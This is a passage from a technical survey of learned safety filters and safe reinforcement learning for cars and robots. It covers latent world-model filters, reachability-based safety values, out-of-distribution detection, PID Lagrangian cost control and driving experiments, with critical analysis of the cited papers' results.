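4. On the vehicle, predict the latent vector that the task policy's action would lead to. If its safety value is above the threshold $\epsilon$, execute the action. Otherwise, execute the safety policy's action.

The classifier's training minimises

$$\frac{1}{N_{\text{safe}}}\sum_{\text{safe } z}\max\{0,\,\delta-l(z)\}+\frac{1}{N_{\text{fail}}}\sum_{\text{failed } z}\max\{0,\,\delta+l(z)\}.$$

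This loss is zero when $l$ is at least $\delta$ on every safe image and at most $-\delta$ on every failed one. If $\delta$ were zero, a network that always outputs zero would also have zero loss.

The update in step 3 has the same form as before, with $\max_u \mathbb{E}[V(z')]$ in place of $\max_u V(x')$. Nakamura and colleagues include the expectation $\mathbb{E}$ because some world models draw the next latent vector at random. The expectation averages over the possible outcomes, whereas the full theory guards against the worst one. They mention taking the worst of several samples as a more cautious option.

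Each rollout starts from the latent vector of a recorded image. In the driving experiment, rollouts last only 25 steps because longer ones drift into states unlike any in the recordings. The safety value can still account for what happens beyond those 25 steps, because each update uses the value estimated for the next state.

### What replaces measured distances and live driving

SAGE needed the distance to the road edge at every step. Labeling each image as safe or failed is easier, since a person can often do it by looking. Labels also work for failures with no natural distance to measure, such as a spill.

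The drawback is that the margin no longer has a unit. The training objective doesn't require an image taken just before a failure to score lower than one taken long before it. A threshold of 0.3 therefore doesn't correspond to a distance in centimetres, and the designer has to find a suitable threshold by trial and error.

In the extreme case, the classifier outputs exactly $\delta$ or $-\delta$ and nothing in between. For a deterministic system, the update then gives

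$$V(z) = \delta\,\big(1-2\,Q_C(z)\big),$$

where $Q_C$ is the discounted failure probability that SQRL learns. With a threshold of zero, the filter steps in when $Q_C$ reaches one half. At $\gamma = 0.99$, that means a certain failure at most 68 steps away. A trained classifier usually does output intermediate values, and any advantage over SQRL has to come from them or from the choice of threshold.

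A latent safety filter trained on recordings also lacks the correction that SAGE's critic received whenever the simulated car left the road. If the world model wrongly predicts that a car will make it round a corner, the error appears in every imagined rollout that reaches the corner, and more training on those rollouts reinforces it.

### Dubins' car, seen in images

Nakamura and colleagues tested the method on Dubins' car, this time with a circular obstacle of radius 0.5 m. The car drives at 1 m/s and can go straight or turn either way at 1.25 radians per second, so its tightest turn has a radius of 0.8 m. If the car is heading for the centre of the obstacle, it can no longer avoid a collision once it is within about 0.52 m of the obstacle's edge.

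The input to the safety value was a latent vector of 544 numbers, which the world model computed from 128-by-128-pixel images and the car's heading. The training data were 2,000 recordings of random driving, each at most five seconds long. The failure labels came from the car's true position. For comparison, the team trained a second critic on the true state and the exact margin, and checked both critics against a grid solution.

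| | True state | Images and heading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| F1 score | 0.987 | 0.984 |
| Unsafe states classified as safe (share of all states) | 1.1% | 0.3% |
| Safe states classified as unsafe (share of all states) | 0.8% | 2.1% |
| Starts from which the safety policy avoided the obstacle | 246 of 250 | 240 of 250 |

The F1 score is 1 for a perfect classifier and falls with both false positives and false negatives. The image-based critic made slightly more errors in total but fewer dangerous ones. Its safety policy was a little worse. The exact controller avoids the obstacle from all 250 starts, so the ten collisions were avoidable.

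The result is very good, but the test was easier than driving with a front camera. The images show both the car and the obstacle, the speed is constant, and the heading is given as an input, so the images and heading together contain the whole state. The experiment therefore tests whether a world model can preserve the relevant information, but not whether a camera on a car can supply it.

In a further experiment, the team removed all right turns from the training data. The resulting filter classified a state as unsafe whenever only a right turn could prevent the collision. Suppose the obstacle's centre lies 0.25 m to the left of the car's path. To miss the obstacle, the car must start a left turn at least 1.18 m before it draws level with the centre, but it can start a right turn as late as 0.77 m before. Between those two points, the car can still avoid the collision by turning right, but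 the filter classifies its state as unsafe because no imagined rollout contains that turn.

This error was on the cautious side because the data lacked an escape. When the data lack a hazard instead, the error is on the unsafe side, as a later experiment with the same car shows.

In the other simulated test, a robot arm had to lift a block from between two others without knocking either over, using two cameras and its joint positions as input. The arm knocked a block over in 36% of 50 runs without a filter and in 20% with the latent safety filter. With an SQRL critic in the same world model, it did so in 28% or 22% of runs, depending on the threshold. The difference between 20% and 22% is a single run, so the stronger evidence is that the arm completed the task safely in 80% of runs with the latent filter but in only 8% with SQRL at the stricter threshold.

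### Borrowing an encoder

Training an encoder takes a lot of data, so one option is to reuse a large vision network already trained on millions of images. Tabbara, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models*, compared five of these networks as the encoder of a safety filter. They either froze the encoder or fine-tuned it, meaning they continued training it along with the safety value.

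One test used a camera version of the CarGoal task from the previous section. The safety value took the car's camera view and 24 motion measurements as input, and the margin came from simulated LiDAR. Without a filter, the car always reached its goal but averaged 61 violations per run. The filters with frozen encoders averaged 48 to 73, so at least one was worse than no filter. Fine-tuning the encoders lowered the averages to between 19 and 49, but those cars reached the goal in at most 32% of runs, which makes the lower counts much less impressive.

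The most consistent encoder across all tasks was a version of DINOv2 that summarises the whole image in one compact vector. A version that kept a separate vector for each patch of the image, about 75,000 numbers in total, did worse in most comparisons. Tabbara and colleagues suspect that so many numbers dilute the ones that matter for safety. But the larger version was better at predicting future images, and its filter worked best on the robot-arm-style task when it used those predictions.

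Fine-tuning changes the latent vectors, so a world model trained on the old ones no longer fits and needs retraining. The team's fine-tuned filters used the critic's value for the proposed action directly, without the world model.

Their only road scenario was one car following another in the CARLA simulator, with a camera behind the windscreen. They used it to test failure classifiers but did not drive with the filters. The classifier results may not predict how well the filters would work in driving, because in their other experiments the encoders with the best classifiers often did not produce the best filters.

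### What one image leaves out

In CarGoal, the filter gets the car's speed from the motion measurements. Without them, it can't determine from a single image whether the car will stop in time, so the latent vector has to carry information from earlier images. Tabbara and colleagues describe two ways to do this. One is to join the vectors of the last few images, and the other is to use a recurrent world model, which keeps a running summary and updates it with each new image.

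More than two images help a network estimate speed. Suppose it estimates the distance to an obstacle from each image with an error of up to 0.5 m, so the difference between two estimates can be wrong by 1 m. If the images are a fifteenth of a second apart, the calculated speed can be wrong by 15 m/s, making the estimate useless. If they are a second apart, the error is at most 1 m/s, provided the speed has stayed constant. A longer memory therefore improves the speed estimate but makes it respond more slowly to sudden braking.

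Memory can't recover information that none of the images showed. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025), a robot arm held a pan of wax on a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax overheated. A filter with only a colour camera failed to lift the pan in 17 of 20 trials. The filter succeeded in every trial when it also had a thermal camera.

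Kim and colleagues measured how much the images reveal with the ratio

$$\frac{I(Y;X)}{H(Y)},$$

where $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the label (safe or overheated) and $I(Y;X)$ is the part of it that the image $X$ removes. The estimated ratio was 0.22 for colour images and 0.80 for thermal images. A classifier on the colour images was nevertheless right 87% of the time, since most images were safe anyway. A developer who looked only at accuracy could easily have missed the problem.

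Training the world model to predict the thermal images as well, still with only the colour camera as input, partly solved the problem. The filter then lifted the pan in all 20 trials, but at widely varying temperatures.

Tyre grip is an obvious counterpart on the road. A developer could record wheel slip on test drives and train the world model to predict it from camera images. If the wax result also holds for driving, the car might learn the right response to a slippery road but begin it too early or too late.

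Some failures are hard to predict even though they are easy to see once they happen. In another experiment, an arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. The camera-based model predicted less than a 20% chance of a spill for more than half of the movements that caused one. Kim and colleagues then lowered the permitted probability of a spill to 2%. This kept spills from full bottles to 14%, but the robot also refused 82% of the harmless pours from empty bottles. With a touch sensor, it refused 40%.

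*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) describes how a filter must treat a safe and an unsafe state alike if they have the same latent vector, so it either blocks the safe one or lets the unsafe one through. The paper compares three ways of using failure labels: training a classifier on top of a finished world model, adding the labels to the world model's training objective, and training a separate encoder. A classifier on top can't recover information the encoder has discarded, while the other two designs train an encoder to keep it. None of them helps if the sensor never recorded the information.

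### Camera against LiDAR on a walking robot

Li (2026), in *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion*, a master's thesis from Washington University in St. Louis, compared camera images, LiDAR scans and the two together as inputs to a safety filter, which also received measurements of the robot's own body. The robot, a 1.32 m tall Unitree G1 humanoid, had to walk to a goal past one or two bins. The margin was the measured distance to the nearest obstacle minus 1 m, and the safety value came from simulated walking rather than imagined rollouts. An optional world model predicted one step ahead.

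The table gives collision rates for the filters without a world model. The real robot walked ten routes with a bin close to the direct path, before and after Li fine-tuned the filters on 157 recorded walks.

| Sensor | Simulation | Real robot, before fine-tuning | Real robot, after fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No filter | 49% | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Camera | 30% | 8 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
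| LiDAR | 20% | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Both | 18% | 2 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

The camera filter's performance dropped far more than the LiDAR filter's in the move to the real robot. This is plausible because LiDAR measures distance directly, while a camera-based network has to infer it from images that look different in the simulated and real laboratories. Adding the world model reduced the camera filter's collisions from 5 to 4 after fine-tuning and made no difference to the other two. Ten routes are too few for small differences to mean much. The simulated figures are also slightly inconsistent, since the collision and collision-free success rates for the robot without a filter add up to 104%.

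The camera filter's memory may have been part of its problem. Li averages the features of the last ten frames, which discards their order. A robot walking towards a bin would produce the same average image features as one backing away from it along the same path, so the filter could distinguish them only by their body measurements.

### Setting the constraint with a picture

The filters described so far have a fixed idea of failure. In *AnySafe*, Agrawal, Seo and colleagues (2025) let the user define it at runtime with an image of the situation to avoid. The encoder turns this image into a latent vector $z_c$, and the margin is

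$$l(z;z_c) = s_{\max} - \cos\big(P(z),\,P(z_c)\big).$$

The cosine measures how similar the present situation is to the forbidden one, and $s_{\max}$ is the greatest similarity allowed. $P$ is a small network that keeps the features relevant to failure. During training, the program picks random images from the recordings as the forbidden situation, so that one safety value $V(z;z_c)$ applies to all of them.

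The team tried this with Dubins' car and 50 different constraint images. The F1 score was 0.971, compared with 0.980 for a latent filter with one fixed obstacle. Most states are safe and dominate the score, so it understates the accuracy lost by making the filter flexible. The flexible filter classified 8.2% of unsafe states as safe, twice the fixed filter's 4.1%. Without $P$, it classified 48% of them as safe, because similarity between raw latent vectors has little to do with danger.

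Training $P$ required the car's true positions, and the method works only for constraint images like those in the recordings. The test images also show the whole scene from a fixed viewpoint, so similar images mean similar positions, but a road car's camera moves with the car and can produce very different images of the same hazard.

### When the world model has not seen the hazard

*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives an example of how a gap in the data can make a safety value wrong. A Dubins car has to avoid two hazards, one of which it never enters in the recordings. When an imagined rollout takes the car into that hazard, the car jumps to a safe place in the next predicted image, so a safety value learned from such rollouts incorrectly marks the hazard as safe.

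To fix this, they count unfamiliarity as a failure. They train several networks to predict the next latent vector and measure how much the predictions differ. The networks are trained on the same recordings, so their predictions should be similar for familiar transitions and differ for unfamiliar ones. The measure leaves out randomness that every network predicts. For example, if every network assigns even odds to a coin toss, their predictions match, so the toss counts as familiar even though its outcome is unpredictable.

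With $\sigma$ for the disagreement, the new margin is

$$\tilde l(z,\sigma) = \min\big\{\,l(z),\;\kappa\,(\sigma_{\max}-\sigma)\,\big\},$$

where $\kappa$ is a positive scaling factor. The margin is negative if the classifier detects a failure or if the disagreement exceeds $\sigma_{\max}$. Because the discounted safety update then works with $\tilde l$, the filter intervenes before the vehicle reaches unfamiliar territory, while there is still a way to avoid it.

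Seo and colleagues set $\sigma_{\max}$ by conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses recordings held back from training to pick a limit that familiar recordings will stay below with a chosen probability. In a test where the recordings contained only safe driving, the filter recognised 95% of the unsafe states with the calibrated limit, but only 43% when the team raised the limit by 0.3.

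In a simulated block-pulling task with a robot arm, the failure rate over 1,000 starting positions was 41% without a filter, 30% with a plain latent filter and 20% with the uncertainty-aware one. The uncertainty-aware filter intervened in 38% of steps, compared with 7% for the plain filter, and 8% of its runs ended without success or failure.

The statistical guarantee covers only how often the method wrongly flags familiar transitions as unfamiliar. It doesn't limit the number of accidents. The vehicle must also start in a familiar state and have a familiar action available. A car that drives into sudden heavy snow may have no such action.

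Disagreement between the networks also can't reveal an error they all share. Nakamura and colleagues found a possible case when testing their original filter on a real arm lifting an open bag of sweets. The filter still prevented spills when they changed the colour of the bag or the table, but it failed with two stiffer bags of another brand. They attribute this to the encoder, which encoded the new bags as similar to the old ones, and the transition network, which had never learned how the new bags move. An icy road that looks dry would present the same problem, because networks trained only on dry roads might all predict normal grip with high confidence.

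### Driving records contain few crashes

The most serious gap for road use is in the training data. Nakamura and colleagues state that their filter protects only against outcomes the world model can predict, so the data must include some failures. They recorded failures by spilling sweets on purpose 150 times, but nobody can deliberately crash cars in traffic to collect such data.

Large driving datasets contain almost no collisions, and the dangerous situations in them nearly always end well. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026), from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, measures how this affects world models' predictions. The team took 100 dashcam recordings of real accidents and gave each model an image from shortly before the impact and the path the car actually took. Half a second before the collision, the existing models Vista and GEM predicted a crash in only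 9% and 12% of cases, respectively.

The predicted videos showed no crash, most often because the car left the path it was supposed to follow, for instance by stopping. In others, the vehicle ahead kept pace so that the gap never closed, or a crossing van vanished.

A latent safety filter built on such a model would be dangerously optimistic. Suppose the world model gives an unavoidable crash a probability of 9%, and the value is $-\delta$ after a crash and $\delta$ otherwise. The expected next value is

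$$0.91\,\delta - 0.09\,\delta = 0.82\,\delta,$$

so the filter considers the car safe by a wide margin half a second before impact. A better classifier would not help, because the predicted images contain no crash to detect.

The Wisconsin team trained a new model on 7,700 clips of routine driving and 7,939 clips from accident videos, of which 6,194 show a crash. Training gave extra weight to the parts of the image that contain other road users. The new model predicted 86% of the collisions half a second ahead.

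It could have achieved this by predicting crashes everywhere, so the team also tested it on uneventful driving. It predicted a collision in 8% of 50 harmless clips from the accident collection, and in no more than 1% of 100 clips from an ordinary driving dataset. That is good for a prediction model, but a filter needs a lower rate. If a filter checked one independent clip every ten seconds, a false alarm rate of 1% would make it brake unnecessarily about every 17 minutes.

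The team also recorded a human-driven research van approaching a pedestrian dummy. For each selected image, each model chose between driving on and braking. Once the dummy had begun to cross, the new model chose to brake in all 30 cases, compared with 30% for Vista. Before the crossing, the new model correctly chose to drive on in 27 of 30 cases and chose to brake too early in the other three.

In these experiments, the model predicts one video for each candidate path, and a reward function scores it for collisions, clearance, progress and comfort. None of the experiments uses a Hamilton-Jacobi safety value, which depends on the best response available from each state. An accident video shows only what happened after one sequence of actions. Determining whether the crash was avoidable also requires the world model to predict correctly what harder braking or a swerve would have done, but the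 accident tests used only the path that ended in the crash. The recordings don't include the driver's actions, so the team had to estimate the car's path from the footage.

### Letting a solver label the images

Another approach needs no crash recordings. If the equations of motion and the positions of the obstacles are known, a reachability solver can calculate which states make a collision unavoidable, and a network can learn to recognise those states in images. Toufighi, Bui and colleagues used this approach in *Decision Boundary Learning for Safe Vision-Based Navigation* (2024). According to Li's summary, they used reachability to label waypoints, the intermediate points a robot might drive to next, as safe or unsafe. A support vector machine, a standard method for separating two classes, then learned the boundary between them.

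In a latent safety filter, the labels mark only failures that have already happened, so the safety value has to be learned through repeated updates that account for later consequences. A solver's labels already account for these consequences, so the network can learn from fixed answers. It therefore needs no discount factor, and errors in one estimate don't spread to others. In the Dubins' car test, Nakamura and colleagues used the grid solution only to score their filter, whereas the supervised approach would use it as training data.

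The drawback is that this approach is again limited by the solver, which can handle only a few variables and needs someone to supply the equations and a map for the training scenes. Any errors in those equations also affect the labels. A solver using the tyreless model that made SafeSAC spin would label many fast approaches to a corner as safe, and the network would learn to predict the same wrong labels.

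Better labels also don't add information to the image. If a picture doesn't show the speed, a network with no other input can at best learn how often each label occurs in the training data.

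## Using the safety value as a training cost for emergency avoidance

Ordinary driving records contain few crashes, so Jiang and colleagues recorded professional test drivers making emergency swerves in a real car. They learned a safety value from these recordings and used it as the training cost in a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), with no filter to override the policy on the road.

The safety value receives six numbers: the car's forward speed, sideways speed and yaw rate (how fast it rotates), and the obstacle's forward distance, sideways distance and heading relative to the car. The policy also receives the car's position and heading on the road. Neither uses images. Jiang and colleagues equipped the car with GPS and inertial sensors but describe no sensor for detecting the obstacle, so their experiments don't test perception.

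### One margin for collisions and spins

To compute the collision part of the margin, the program treats the car and the obstacle as rectangles, each 5 m long and 3 m wide. Passenger cars are about 2 m wide, so this includes some padding. The program measures the gap between the rectangles along the length and width of each one and takes the largest, because two rectangles that are apart in any of these directions can't overlap. If the obstacle's centre is 40 m straight ahead and both rectangles point the same way, the gap is 35 m lengthwise and −3 m sideways, so the margin is 35 m. When the car is alongside the obstacle with their centres 4 m apart, the gap is −5 m lengthwise and 1 m sideways, so the margin is 1 m.

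The stability part is

$$l_{\text{stab}} = C_f C_r\,(a+b)^2 + m v^2\,(C_r\, b - C_f\, a),$$

where $m$ is the car's mass, $v$ its forward speed, and $a$ and $b$ the distances from its centre of gravity to the front and rear axles. $C_f$ and $C_r$ measure how much extra sideways force the front and rear tyres produce if they slip at a slightly larger angle. Both fall towards zero as the tyres approach their limit. If the rear tyres get there first, only the term $-mv^2 C_f a$ remains, so the margin is negative and the car tends to spin. If the front tyres get there first, the margin stays positive and the car runs wide. A car that slides straight on towards the obstacle therefore counts as stable, and only the collision part can register the danger.

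Jiang and colleagues scale the two parts to similar sizes and combine them with a smooth version of the minimum. With signs reversed so that positive means safe, it is

$$l = -\frac{1}{\kappa}\log\Big(e^{-\kappa\, l_{\text{coll}}} + e^{-\kappa\, l_{\text{stab}}}\Big).$$

The result is always a little below the smaller of the two. With $\kappa = 10$, for example, two margins of 0.05 combine to −0.02, so the car counts as unsafe although it has broken neither constraint. This error is conservative and disappears when one margin is much larger than the other. After the scaling, however, the margin is no longer in metres.

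### Crashes without crashing

Five test drivers made more than 300 avoidance runs with a stationary obstacle on a straight road, at various speeds and starting distances. Jiang and colleagues enlarged the data by mirroring the recordings and shifting positions at random. The resulting dataset had about 4.4 million transitions, and about 35% of its trajectories included collisions.

The shifting probably helps explain the large number of collisions. The safety value depends only on the obstacle's position relative to the car, so moving both together would change nothing. Moving only the obstacle can put it in the path of a car that never hit anything. The result is still a valid example, because the car's response to steering and braking doesn't depend on where the obstacle is. This is harder with a camera-based method, because moving the obstacle would mean editing every image.

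The 4.4 million transitions still contain only the manoeuvres from the original runs. Friction isn't among the six inputs, so the learned value applies to the grip in the recordings. Jiang and colleagues plot the value for a friction coefficient of 0.3, typical of a very slippery road. As speed rises from 10 to 15 m/s, the region from which the car can no longer avoid a failure grows mainly in front of the obstacle. When the car points to one side, the region becomes lopsided.

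### Learning only from actions that drivers tried

The discounted safety update uses the value of the best action in the next state. Searching for that action is risky when training uses only fixed recordings, because the critic may overrate actions that no driver took. For example, if no driver applied full steering lock at 15 m/s and the critic overrates it, the maximum can select that action, and no new experience will correct the error.

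Zheng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Feasibility-Guided Diffusion Model*, proposed a way to avoid this search, and Jiang and colleagues adopted it. Training alternates between two networks. The first learns $Q(x,u)$ from the usual target of the discounted safety update, with $\gamma = 0.99$ and with $V(x')$ in place of the maximum over actions. The second learns $V(x)$ by asymmetric regression on the recorded actions, minimising

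$$w(\xi)\,\xi^2,\qquad \xi = Q(x,u)-V(x),\qquad w(\xi)=\begin{cases}0.8 & \xi>0\\ 0.2 & \xi<0.\end{cases}$$

An error counts four times as much if the recorded action's value is higher than $V$, which pulls $V$ towards the values of the safer actions. If half the recorded actions in a state have a value of 3 and half have −1, ordinary regression gives 1, while the asymmetric version gives 2.2. A ratio larger than four would bring the result closer to the maximum of 3. The program never has to evaluate an action that isn't in the data.

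The drawback is that the regression's result depends on how often drivers chose the good action. If only one action in twenty has the value 3, the regression gives −0.3 and the state counts as unsafe, even though the recordings contain an escape.

Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, measured this kind of error for the method of Zheng and colleagues. They used a Dubins car with a circular obstacle, gave the networks the car's position and heading, and compared the result with a grid solution. Zheng and colleagues' method classified none of the unsafe states as safe, but 5.5% of the safe states as unsafe. Wang and Zhang's own method classified 0.4% of the unsafe states as safe, but only 0.6% of the safe states as unsafe. It needs no discount factor and trains a series of yes-or-no classifiers, each predicting safety one step further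 ahead than the last. A state generally passes a round if the classifier estimates that at least a tenth of the recorded actions lead safely to a state that passed the previous round.

The cautious result may not carry over to the emergency swerves, because the Dubins recordings included much random and extreme steering, whereas test drivers try to respond correctly. Six variables are about the most a grid solver can handle, and Jiang and colleagues report no comparison of their safety value with an exact solution.

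The safety value is also based on more control over the car than the policy has. The recorded actions used to learn it include steering, driving and braking, but the policy only steers, while a separate controller tries to hold the speed. A state can therefore have a positive safety value because a driver could brake and swerve at the same time, which this policy can't do.

### A cost that starts at the boundary

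The training cost for a state is

$$c(x) = \min\Big\{1,\;\max\Big\{0,\,-\frac{V(x)}{s}\Big\}\Big\}.$$

The training cost is zero throughout the learned safe set. Outside the set, it rises in proportion to the expected violation until it reaches its maximum of 1 at $V=-s$. This cap keeps a few extreme states from dominating training, while the slope still distinguishes slight violations from severe ones.

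If the safety value were exact, the cost would start only once failure was unavoidable. That would be too late to prevent the failure in that run, but a cost critic learns to predict the cost from earlier states, so the policy can learn to avoid actions that lead to it. The design has no counterpart to SAGE's 3 m threshold. A car barely inside the learned safe set incurs no cost, so any overestimate of the safety value shortens the distance at which training starts to discourage approaching a hazard.

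### The PID-controlled multiplier

As in PPO-Lagrangian, a multiplier $\lambda$ sets how heavily the cost counts against the reward. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, showed that the usual update is what engineers call integral control, because it adds up past excesses over the cost limit. Integral control on its own tends to react late and overshoot. They therefore added the other two parts of a standard PID controller, one proportional to the present excess and one that responds to its rate of change:

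$$\lambda = \max\big\{0,\; K_P\, e + I + K_D\, D\big\}.$$

- $e = J_c - d$ is the present excess of the cost $J_c$ over the limit $d$.
- $I$ is the running total of $K_I\, e$, which may not fall below zero.
- $D$ is the latest rise in cost, or zero if the cost is falling.

Suppose the limit is 1 and the cost in three successive updates is 3, 2 and 1. With only the integral term and $K_I = 0.1$, the multiplier is 0.2, 0.3 and 0.3. It is still at its highest when the cost reaches the limit, so it keeps pushing the cost down further than necessary. If we add $K_P = 0.5$, the multiplier is 1.2, 0.8 and 0.3, so the correction is strong at first and weakens as the cost approaches the limit. The $D$ term can raise the multiplier even before the cost exceeds the limit, for example when the cost rises from 0.4 to 0.8.

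With the ordinary update, Stooke and colleagues saw costs oscillate or overshoot in most of the Safety Gym tasks they tried, and the proportional term damped both. A much larger $K_I$ also removed the oscillations, but it made the multiplier swing between extremes, and the robots earned less reward.

The extra terms add settings, which Stooke and colleagues tuned by hand. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, object that good settings for one task rarely suit another. Their method continually estimates the drift in the cost and compensates for it, and gradually tightens the limit from the policy's initial cost. They report up to 74% fewer violations on standard benchmarks. Both papers may well be right, since the PID version can be less sensitive to $K_I$ than the ordinary update and still need retuning for a new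 task.

### Ten seeds in simulation

In the simulated test, the car must get round an obstacle centred 40 m along a straight road, then return to its lane and reach a target at 80 m. The friction coefficient is 0.3, so the tyres can provide at most about 2.9 m/s² of acceleration in any direction. From 15 m/s, the speed used in the later real-car test, stopping takes about 38 m. Moving 3 m sideways, enough for the rectangles representing the car and obstacle to clear each other, takes about 1.4 seconds, or 21 m of road, ignoring the time the tyres need to build up force. If the car starts at 0 m, it has 35 m of free road, so braking alone would fail but a swerve can work.

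Jiang and colleagues trained three variants with SAC, using ten random seeds for each. One variant replaced the safety value in the cost with the present margin, which leaves the cost at zero until the car hits the obstacle or becomes unstable. Another kept the safety value but used the ordinary multiplier update.

| Variant | Avoided collision | Reached the target | Lowest safety value | Mean steering angle |
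| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full method | 100% | 100% | 0.019 | 5.3° |
| Present margin instead of safety value | 100% | 70% | 0.001 | 5.9° |
| Ordinary multiplier instead of PID | 100% | 90% | 0.017 | 6.6° |

All three variants avoided the obstacle every time, so the experiment doesn't show that the safety value prevents collisions. The reward already penalized collisions, which may have been enough to prevent them, and no variant was trained without a safety cost to test this. The variants differed in what happened after the swerve. A car that missed the target had left the road or turned too far from the road's direction.

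The safety value doesn't account for leaving the road, since its margin covers only the obstacle and the car's stability, so the improvement from 70% to 100% must be indirect. A plausible explanation is that the policy learned to swerve in a way that left the car stable enough to return to its lane, and the smaller steering angles are consistent with this.

Ten seeds is a small sample for comparing these percentages. If each seed contributed one run, the first two variants together failed in three of 20 runs, and all three failures would fall in the weaker group by chance about one time in ten. On the same assumption, the PID controller makes a difference of only one run. The training curves add some support for both the safety value and the PID controller. Without the safety value, the reward levelled off lower and varied more between seeds, and with the ordinary multiplier it dropped sharply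 early in training before recovering.

The safety values in the table are hard to interpret because they have no unit and no known error. Jiang and colleagues prove in an appendix that if each update has an error of at most $\varepsilon$, the accumulated error is at most $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, which is 100 times as large at $\gamma = 0.99$. An error of 0.0002 per update could therefore account for the whole 0.019.

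### One documented run per method on the real car

Jiang and colleagues then installed the policy in a Changan Deepal SL03, a production car weighing about 2.2 tonnes. They drove it at about 15 m/s on a test surface with a friction coefficient of roughly 0.3, with electronic stability control switched off. They compared the policy with an earlier method that plans a collision-free path and follows it with a model predictive controller.

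| Measurement | Learned policy | Planner and controller |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Peak yaw rate | 15.5°/s | 32.1°/s |
| Peak sideways speed | 0.67 m/s | 1.24 m/s |
| Peak steering angle | 4.96° | 11.25° |
| Mean steering rate | 5.14°/s | 9.10°/s |
| Lowest safety value | 0.031 | 0.022 |

Both methods avoided the obstacle. At 15 m/s on this surface, a car can sustain a yaw rate of only about 11°/s, because the tyres can't bend its path any faster. Under the planner, the car briefly rotated at almost three times that rate, so its body was turning much faster than its path and it was sliding. The learned policy exceeded the limit by much less.

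Jiang and colleagues show one trajectory for each method and don't state how many runs they made, so the measurements can't show how much either method varies from run to run. They mention that the surface was uneven, and a patch with more or less grip could account for some of the difference. Because the comparison changes the whole control system at once, it can't isolate the contribution of the safety value. The yaw rate and steering angle are better evidence than the safety value in the last row, since training optimised the policy against that same learned value.

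The policy's steering angle averaged 5.3° in simulation but never exceeded 4.96° on the real car, so the real manoeuvre was evidently gentler than the simulated ones. Jiang and colleagues don't explain why, though speed or grip may have differed.

### What a cost limit of 1 permits

Jiang and colleagues set the limit on the expected discounted cost at 1.0, with a discount factor of 0.99. A car that incurs the maximum cost at every step has a total of 100, so the limit looks strict. But suppose a car leaves the safe set 100 steps into a run, incurs the full cost for 20 steps and then crashes, which ends the run. The discounted cost of this run is

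$$0.99^{100}\times\frac{1-0.99^{20}}{1-0.99}\approx 6.7.$$

Even with a perfect safety value, a policy could crash like this in 15% of its runs and still meet the limit if all other runs had zero cost. The collision penalty in the reward discourages such a policy, and none of the tested policies crashed.

Zheng and colleagues criticise positive cost limits for this reason. A limit of zero would rule out almost every policy, because a network's estimate of a total cost is hardly ever exactly zero. Their method instead requires the safety value to be non-negative for the actions the policy takes in each state of the learned safe set. Outside the set, the objective is much the same as in RCRL. *Safe Score Matching* (2026) uses the same kind of constraint for policies that learn by interacting with their environment.

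Constraints on each state still depend on the accuracy of the learned value. Wang and Zhang compared their method with that of Zheng and colleagues in nine simulated driving tasks, with a limit of 10 per run on the cost for collisions and leaving the road. Zheng and colleagues' method averaged 38% of the limit and exceeded it in one task. Wang and Zhang's method averaged 3% and earned more reward, but 3% is still an average cost of 0.3 per run, so some violations occurred.

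### The worst case that drops out of the training target

The theory in Jiang and colleagues guards against the worst disturbance. With $x'_d$ for the next state under disturbance $d$, their discounted update is

$$Q(x,u) = (1-\gamma)\,l(x) + \gamma\,\min_{d}\,\min\Big\{l(x),\,\max_{u'}Q(x'_d,u')\Big\}.$$

The training target has no $\min_d$. It uses the next state from the recording, so it reflects only the disturbance that occurred. Zheng and colleagues use the same target and don't claim to cover disturbances. The survey by Ganai and colleagues likewise presents the sampled update for systems without randomness.

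Minimizing the squared error over repeated recordings makes $Q$ an average over disturbances. Suppose the drivers took the same action in the same state ten times. Nine times the next state had a value of 2, and once the car hit a slicker patch and the value was −4. If the present margin is above 2 and we ignore the discount, the learned value is 1.4, which counts as safe, but the theory requires the worst-case value of −4.

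In practice no two recordings match exactly, so a flexible network may attribute a lucky outcome to the driver's action, and the asymmetric regression then favours that action. Jiang and colleagues describe the learned value as accounting for disturbances, but only their equations account for the worst case. Their convergence proof concerns the equation with $\min_d$, so it doesn't make the sampled target a worst-case guarantee. Matching the equations more closely would require an adversary that chooses disturbances during training, or worst-case sampling from a world model, as Nakamura and colleagues suggest.

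### A worst-case cyclist

*Interacting safely with cyclists using Hamilton-Jacobi reachability and reinforcement learning* (Noronha and Oh, 2026) studies overtaking cyclists. It keeps the worst-case assumption and illustrates its drawback. Noronha and Oh completed the work in 2020 and posted it in February 2026. Their safety value has three inputs, which a grid solver can handle easily: the distance along the road, the sideways distance and the relative speed between car and cyclist. The disturbance is the cyclist's acceleration, adjusted to reflect how threatened a cyclist might feel. This adjustment adds states where a slow car is very close.

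Researchers used the safety value as part of the reward for a driving policy and tested the policy on 60 recorded encounters from Michigan. The policy spent 31.6% of the time steps in states that the solver classed as unsafe and took 233 seconds in total, compared with 39.0% and 253 seconds for the human drivers. An agent trained with the unadjusted safety value was faster, at 199 seconds, but spent 36.8% of the time steps in unsafe states.

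None of the three had a collision. Human drivers can spend 39% of their time in "unsafe" states without hitting anyone, so the cyclists assumed in the worst case are far more hostile than real ones. The model probably makes the safety value more pessimistic still, because in the published equations the car can change only the relative speed and can't steer away. Since the safety value is part of the reward, the policy can accept a worse safety value to save time, which makes it a weaker constraint than the cost limit of Jiang and colleagues.

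### Changing the policy only where it can recover

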